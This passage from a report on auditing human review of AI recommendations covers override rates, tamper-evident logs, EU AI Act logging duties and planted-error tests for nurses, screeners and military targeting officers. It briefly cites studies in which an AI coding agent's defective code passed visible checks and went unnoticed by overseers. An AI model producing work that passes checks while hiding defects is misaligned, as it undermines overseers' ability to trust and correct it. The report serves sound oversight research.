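Rare errors are much harder to measure. If the experts had found no errors in the 400 approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or 75 missed errors across all approvals. Since the nurses caught 35, their detection rate could be as low as 32 per cent. To show that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is wrong, experts would have to check about 3,000 approvals and find no errors. An institution with a very accurate machine may therefore struggle to show from its records alone that its human review is good.

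Experts also disagree about borderline cases. If two experts give different answers for 8 per cent of the files, a measured error rate of 6 per cent could be mostly differences of opinion. The auditor should report a separate count of the errors that both experts agreed on.

The result also depends on what evidence the experts receive. If they see only what the reviewers could see, their judgments measure how well the reviewers used that information. Experts who judged the Minab school from its outdated database entry would have made the same mistake as the officers. They would need a source outside the file to find such an error. An auditor can ask the experts to judge each case twice, first from the reviewer's file and then with the additional evidence. A large difference between the two error rates would show that the reviewers lacked information.

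### Comparing reviewers, shifts and busy hours

An overall override rate can hide a group of reviewers who approve almost everything. Suppose the insurer's day nurses receive 8,000 recommendations and change 400, while the night nurses receive 2,000 and change two. The overall rate is 4 per cent, but the night rate is 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of the night recommendations are wrong, the night nurses caught at most two of the 100 errors.

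This comparison is fair only if both shifts receive similar cases. The night queue might consist mostly of simple renewals, which the software rarely gets wrong. Some institutions assign cases to reviewers at random, so everyone gets roughly the same share of wrong recommendations and comparisons are easy. Elsewhere, the auditor has to compare similar cases or have experts review a separate sample from each shift.

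A nurse who overrides far more often than colleagues may be more careful than they are, or less competent. The expert sample can also help by showing whether that nurse's overrides were right.

Comparing the same reviewers at quiet and busy times controls for differences between people. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, reports repeated warnings from researchers that review becomes "ceremonial" when reviewers have too much work or the machine's output is fluent enough. It also notes that most independent evaluations of oversight were done in simulated conditions, so a log of real work is worth checking for the same pattern.

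Suppose the nurses change 5 per cent of recommendations when the queue is short and 0.5 per cent when it is long. If the mix of cases is the same and experts find nearly all the changes correct, the busy nurses miss about nine in ten of the errors they would otherwise have caught.

If experts find that a software update doubled the machine's error rate but the override rate stayed the same, the reviewers probably aren't responding to the errors.

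### How logs mislead

Software often measures review time from when a reviewer opens a case until the decision. A nurse who goes to lunch with a case on the screen then appears to have studied it for 40 minutes. If this happens in ten of 1,000 cases and the nurse approves the rest in five seconds each, the average review time rises to 29 seconds. The median, or middle value, stays at five. An auditor should therefore ask for individual times and a record of scrolling, typing and opened files.

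Reviewers may also paste the same reason into several files. A search for identical wording will find these, but a standard phrase can suit a standard case, so it is better to check whether the reason fits the file. Even a specific reason is weaker evidence of human review than it used to be, because a language model can write one that mentions the patient's diagnosis and the date of the last scan. A useful log would record whether the reviewer typed the reason, pasted it or accepted a generated draft.

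A reviewer can also do a lot of real work without making the right check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign of failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of those defects. A log of their sessions would have shown plenty of activity despite the defects they missed.

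An institution that worries about rubber-stamping may set a minimum number of overrides. Nurses who must change 3 per cent of recommendations can meet the target by granting fifteen days instead of fourteen in cases where the difference hardly matters. An auditor might notice that the changes are small, cluster at the end of the month, or stop once a nurse reaches the target. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends judging the quality of overrides, along with how often reviewers escalate cases and whether they could change outcomes.

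Someone may also edit the log later. After a complaint, a supervisor might fill in a missing reason or correct a wrong time. Such edits can be honest, so a good log allows them but keeps both versions and records who made the change and when. If the institution can overwrite old entries, the auditor may see only the final version.

### Hash chains and outside time stamps

Institutions can make later changes detectable with hashes, the short strings of characters that companies also use to recognise known abuse images. For this purpose they need a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one digit of the record. Nobody can in practice construct a second record with the same hash. The insurer could protect its log like this:

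1. When a nurse decides the first case of the day, the software calculates a hash of the record.
2. The software copies that hash into the record of the second case, then calculates a hash of the second record. It continues in the same way, so the last hash of the day depends on every record before it.
3. Each evening, the insurer sends the last hash to an independent time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date and time. A regulator keeps a copy.
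4. Months later, an auditor recalculates the whole chain from the insurer's records and compares the result with the regulator's copy.

Suppose a manager changes Nurse 27's review time from five seconds to five minutes. The hash of that record changes and no longer matches the old hash stored in the next record. A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash to hide the mismatch. But the last hash would then differ from the copy outside the company, and the auditor would know that somebody had altered that day's records. Deleting or inserting a case would have the same effect.

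The method does not detect changes made before the evening time stamp, which is a reason to send hashes more often. It also does not detect decisions that never entered the log. To find those, the auditor needs an independent count, such as the number of letters the insurer posted. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for controlling and recording the actions of AI agents, includes a similar test. Its designers plan to compare the log with the actions observed at the receiving systems, even when parts of the software crash, and to treat any missing record as a defect, but they do not yet have results.

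A hash chain also can't show that anyone thought about a case. Nurse 27's five-second approval would pass the check because nobody altered it. The chain proves that a record hasn't changed since it was time-stamped, but the record could have been wrong from the start, for example because a supervisor used Nurse 27's login or the computer's clock was wrong.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce logs, but it requires few details about the reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. A manufacturer might record what reviewers do for those purposes, but the article does not mention review times, opened files or reviewers' reasons.

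The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even these logs would show only who verified a result, not how carefully they checked it.

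Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the matching duty for the companies that supply the systems. Six months is short for an audit, as a US case illustrates. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 over a practice that journalists had documented with figures from early 2022. A European company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted those from early 2022 before such a lawsuit began. A complainant should ask the organisation to preserve its logs before arguing over what they show.

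Like the Act's oversight rules, the logging duties have been postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

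Technical standards may fill in some of the details. A company that follows a published harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But by October 2026 only a standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date. The draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so a log could meet that definition and contain little about the reviewer. The draft is stricter on retention than the six-month minimum. Where harm is irreversible, organisations would have to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause.

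A separate international draft covers human actions in more detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, explains that under this draft, interventions by users or operators would trigger a log entry with a time stamp and, where privacy rules permit, the person's identity. An auditor would want to know whether an approval counts as an intervention, because if it doesn't, reviewers who approve everything could leave almost no record.

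Even before the duties apply, an auditor can ask for the evidence that organisations will need. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends that they instead name the reviewer and document that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, who handles a case next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

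### Logging in military systems

The AI Act excludes purely military and national security systems, so its logging duties do not apply to them. The text quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* applies this exclusion whatever type of organisation carries out the activity, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. A system that police also use against ordinary crime is not exclusively military, although Verfassungsblog warns that the line between national and public security is hard to draw.

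The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These would help an investigator understand the software, but they would not show what an officer read before approving a target.

US forces keep detailed records of some operations, such as the Uruzgan transcript and the casualty files from Iraq and Syria. But those files mostly concern strikes without AI recommendations, so they do not show what Maven stores about the officers who approve its output. The Minab case suggests that an inspector might also need logs from more than one system.

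An inspector could ask Central Command whether Maven records which images an officer opened, how long each image stayed on the screen, and whether the officer saw a warning about old intelligence. Central Command could publish the number of proposed and rejected targets and the median review time without identifying any target. To interpret those figures, the inspector would still need experts with security clearances to reassess a sample of approved targets.

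Armed forces can also make later changes to a secret log detectable. A hash does not reveal the record behind it if the software first adds a random number to each record, which keeps outsiders from testing guesses about its contents. An army could deposit one hash a day with a court or a parliamentary committee while the log stayed classified. Investigators who gained access years later could check whether anyone had altered the records since the day of the strike.

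## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A log can show that a nurse opened the physiotherapy notes and spent six minutes on a case, but not whether the nurse would have noticed a wrong recommendation. An auditor can test this by planting cases with known errors in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they stop. This measures the detection rate directly, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate how often the machine errs.

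Companies already run a similar test by sending their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing the same with AI advice.

### Running the test

Suppose the invented insurer lets an auditor test whether its nurses catch recommendations for too little care. The auditor would proceed as follows:

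1. Choose realistic errors, ideally of the kinds experts found when they rechecked past approvals. The auditor copies a closed case in which the patient needed twenty days, invents a new name and changes the recommendation to fourteen.
2. Fix the correct answers in advance. Two experts judge each case from the file the nurses will see, and the auditor drops any case on which they disagree.
3. Mix the cases into ordinary work, on every shift and on both busy and quiet days.
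4. Keep the nurses unaware of which cases are tests. They can know that tests take place, but a planted case must look like any other, down to its reference number.
5. Block any real action. The software must hold back the letter whatever the nurse decides, and a manager must be able to stop the test at once.
6. Score the results, counting both the errors the nurses caught and the correct recommendations they rejected.

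To count wrongful rejections, the auditor needs cases known to be correct. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tested a chatbot on chemistry problems by pairing a verified case with copies meant to differ in a single fact. The same design works for people if one nurse receives the correct version and another the altered one. Lavinda also scored noticing an error separately from correcting it, because the chatbot once recognised a mistake but kept the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a nurse who changes fourteen days to fifteen when the patient needs twenty has noticed something wrong but not corrected it.

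Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing tools. Together the tools caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. People may differ from software, but a test with only visible mistakes could overstate how well they catch errors too. At the insurer, the auditor could leave a patient's recent falls out of the summary on the nurse's screen but keep them in the physiotherapy notes.

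Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after the test, because staff may become anxious about being tricked or start rejecting good advice. They also warn that a live test is riskier where decisions are urgent or irreversible.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system identifies the image as fake and removes it, and the screener inspects the bag again. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

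*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analyses about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Each screener had to see roughly 100 false images before the scores were reliable enough to give a first indication of who was better at the job. The paper recommends a more reliable score, and therefore more images, before an airport imposes consequences on anyone.

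The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did well on the projected images were more likely to find these items, but overall the screeners found only 79 per cent of them, a lower rate than for the projected images. A screener who scores 90 per cent on projected images will therefore probably catch fewer than 90 per cent of real weapons.

Some of the false images are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34 per cent to have a visual flaw or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 per cent of images of bags.

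These clues may not distort the scores much. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that screeners more easily spotted weapons that lay at an odd angle to everything else, but estimated that without this clue the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Familiarity with the images is harder to rule out. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

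### Why people miss rare errors

The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half of the displays, 16 per cent of those that appeared in a tenth, and 30 per cent of those that appeared in one in a hundred. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also want more evidence before reporting a target.

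Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists. Over nine months, they planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and number, kept it out of the official records, and revealed the test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

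The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a specialist who expected to find cancers. The rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole difference, because the six also knew that the laboratory session was a study.

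An auditor who plants too many errors therefore makes reviewers look better than they are. If the insurer's software is wrong once in 100 cases, planting one error per 1,000 cases barely changes how often the nurses see errors. Planting one per ten cases would make errors common and probably easier to catch. The planted cancers raised the share of cancers in the hospital's queue from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, which the researchers considered too small a change to matter.

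The rarity of errors also affects how to score the test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring a machine as a signal-detection task, a framework from psychology that separates the ability to recognize errors from the willingness to object. When errors are rare, reviewers mainly become less willing to object. They can raise their detection rate just by objecting more often, so the auditor has to compare that rate with their false-rejection rate.

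### Tests of people who review AI output

In one experiment, doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They submitted 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

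*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for the 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. They knew that code could pass the visible checks and still be wrong, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

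Participants' alertness also faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after the agent's code had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but reviewers who have just learned of a mistake seem to be unusually careful. An auditor measuring ordinary vigilance should therefore withhold the results until the test is over, although immediate feedback, as at airports, may be better for training.

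Planted errors can also show whether a new review screen helps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that listed the requirements of an AI agent's task and the assumptions the agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An institution that advertises faster reviews and satisfied reviewers after a redesign still has to show that the reviewers catch more errors.

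### How many errors to plant

Suppose the auditor plants 60 errors and the nurses catch 12, or 20 per cent. Another 60 errors of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95 per cent interval, calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95 times in 100, is about 12 to 32 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the nurses would miss about two thirds of the errors, so 60 cases are enough to refute a claim of careful review.

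Showing that review is good takes more cases. If the nurses catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 5 per cent, because reviewers who miss one error in 20 would catch 60 in a row nearly 5 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>60</sup>). Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To show that the nurses miss fewer than one error in 100, the auditor would need about 300 planted errors and no misses.

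| Errors planted | Errors caught | Measured detection rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 12–32% |
| 240 | 48 | 20% | 15–26% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% | At least 95% |
| 300 | 300 | 100% | At least 99% |

Planting four times as many errors makes the interval about half as wide. At the insurer, where 40 nurses close 4,800 requests a day, planting one error per 1,000 requests would yield 60 planted errors in about 13 working days.

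These calculations assume that the planted errors, and the reviewers who received them, are representative of those the auditor wants to know about. If three nurses handled all 60 errors, the auditor would learn little about the other 37 nurses. If all 40 shared them, each would see only one or two. The combined results would be enough to judge the group, but one or two errors are far too few to justify disciplining an individual. A test that uses only obvious errors also gives the auditor little information about how well reviewers catch subtle ones.

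### Separating bad advice from hard cases

A nurse who misses a planted error may have trusted the software, or the case may have been too hard for any nurse. Two other designs help distinguish these explanations.

In one version of the test, reviewers record their own answer before they see the recommendation, so the auditor can count how often they abandon a right answer for wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer and the advice agree, the case provides no evidence about reliance, because the reviewer might not have followed different advice.

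People don't always defer to AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. When their first answer was right, the AI systems misled them only 1.7 per cent of the time, but this rose above 10 per cent when the systems agreed on a wrong answer. An institution that presents agreement between two tools as a safeguard should therefore check whether the tools make the same mistakes.

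Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer can be a safeguard as well as a test. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, hides the AI's assessment until reviewers have finished their own. In one of Kunar's experiments, 20 novices looked for cancers in mammograms with computer marks to help them. They missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks, mainly because wrong marks misled them less, but they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of the image when they knew the marks would follow, perhaps because they expected the computer to catch what they missed.

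The insurer's nurses normally see the recommendation first, so a judge-first test would change the work it was meant to measure. The second design avoids this by altering the recommendation for some reviewers and leaving the file the same. Suppose half the nurses see a correct recommendation of twenty days and the other half see an incorrect one of fourteen. If 8 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second grant fourteen days, the altered recommendation accounts for the 52-point difference. The auditor could also give the file to a third group with no recommendation. If 55 per cent of that group also grant fourteen days, the case is hard, and the wrong advice made the nurses only slightly worse than they would have been with no advice.

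*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, compared people who saw an AI's suggestions with people who saw none. On questions where the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestions made more mistakes. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased the mistakes further.

The mammogram study with 27 radiologists that the EDPS described also used altered recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These results show how strongly a suggestion can sway specialists, but not how often they would miss errors at work,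 where a usable system would presumably be wrong less often.

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in ordinary work | The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop at their normal pace | Why they miss the others |
| Own judgment first | How often reviewers give up a right answer for wrong advice | How they behave when the advice comes first |
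| Altered recommendations for some reviewers | How much the recommendation itself changes decisions | How many errors they catch when errors are rare |

### Testing officers who approve targets

Nobody should plant a false target in a live targeting system. If the safeguard against acting on it failed, a unit could attack the people at that location. The false entry could also remain after the test, and the outdated listing of the Minab school shows how long a wrong entry can stay in a military database. Hunter and colleagues describe a hypothetical drill for officers who watch for military threats, and they restrict it to a dedicated training environment.

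An army could run the test in an exercise, or on a copy of past cases with no connection to the live system. Inspectors could take approved targets that were later found to be mistakes, change the names and places, and mix them with sound ones. Some errors should be visible in the target file. Others, like the one at Minab, should be detectable only if the officer checks a newer image or another database. If officers catch the first kind and miss the second, better information would help them more than a warning about trusting machines.

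Like the laboratory experiments, an exercise lacks real stakes and much of the pressure of war, and officers who know someone is watching may take unusual care. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. A targeting test should therefore last for hours at the pace the unit kept in its busiest week. Poor results at a gentle pace would be strong evidence against a claim of careful review in war, but good results would support the claim only for similar conditions.

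Officers will look for signs of a test, as screeners do. A planted file may have unusually tidy formatting or lack the routine messages that accumulate around a real target, and colleagues may warn each other. Inspectors can make tests harder to recognize by using each error only a few times and including sessions with no planted errors. Afterwards, they should ask the officers which cases they suspected were planted, and report the detection rate with and without those cases.

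Neither the unit under test nor the software's supplier should hold the answers, because the unit's commander and the supplier both have an interest in a good score. Britain's aviation security programme is a precedent. An outside contractor, QinetiQ, creates and manages its false images for cabin baggage, according to the company's own *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. For targeting, an inspector general's office with security clearances could keep the answers and deposit a hash of them with a court before the test.

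There appears to be no public record of an armed force planting errors among AI-recommended targets to test the people who approve them, though one may have done so in secret. The closest published work is the West Point experiment, in which cadets sometimes received wrong advice about whether an aircraft was hostile. Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' own tests reveal little about how people use these systems under stress, and they call for independent auditors who can examine how people and machines work together. They also cite the Pentagon's claim, made in a report, that an AI assistant cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. Planting errors in that information would have shown whether the faster checks still caught them.
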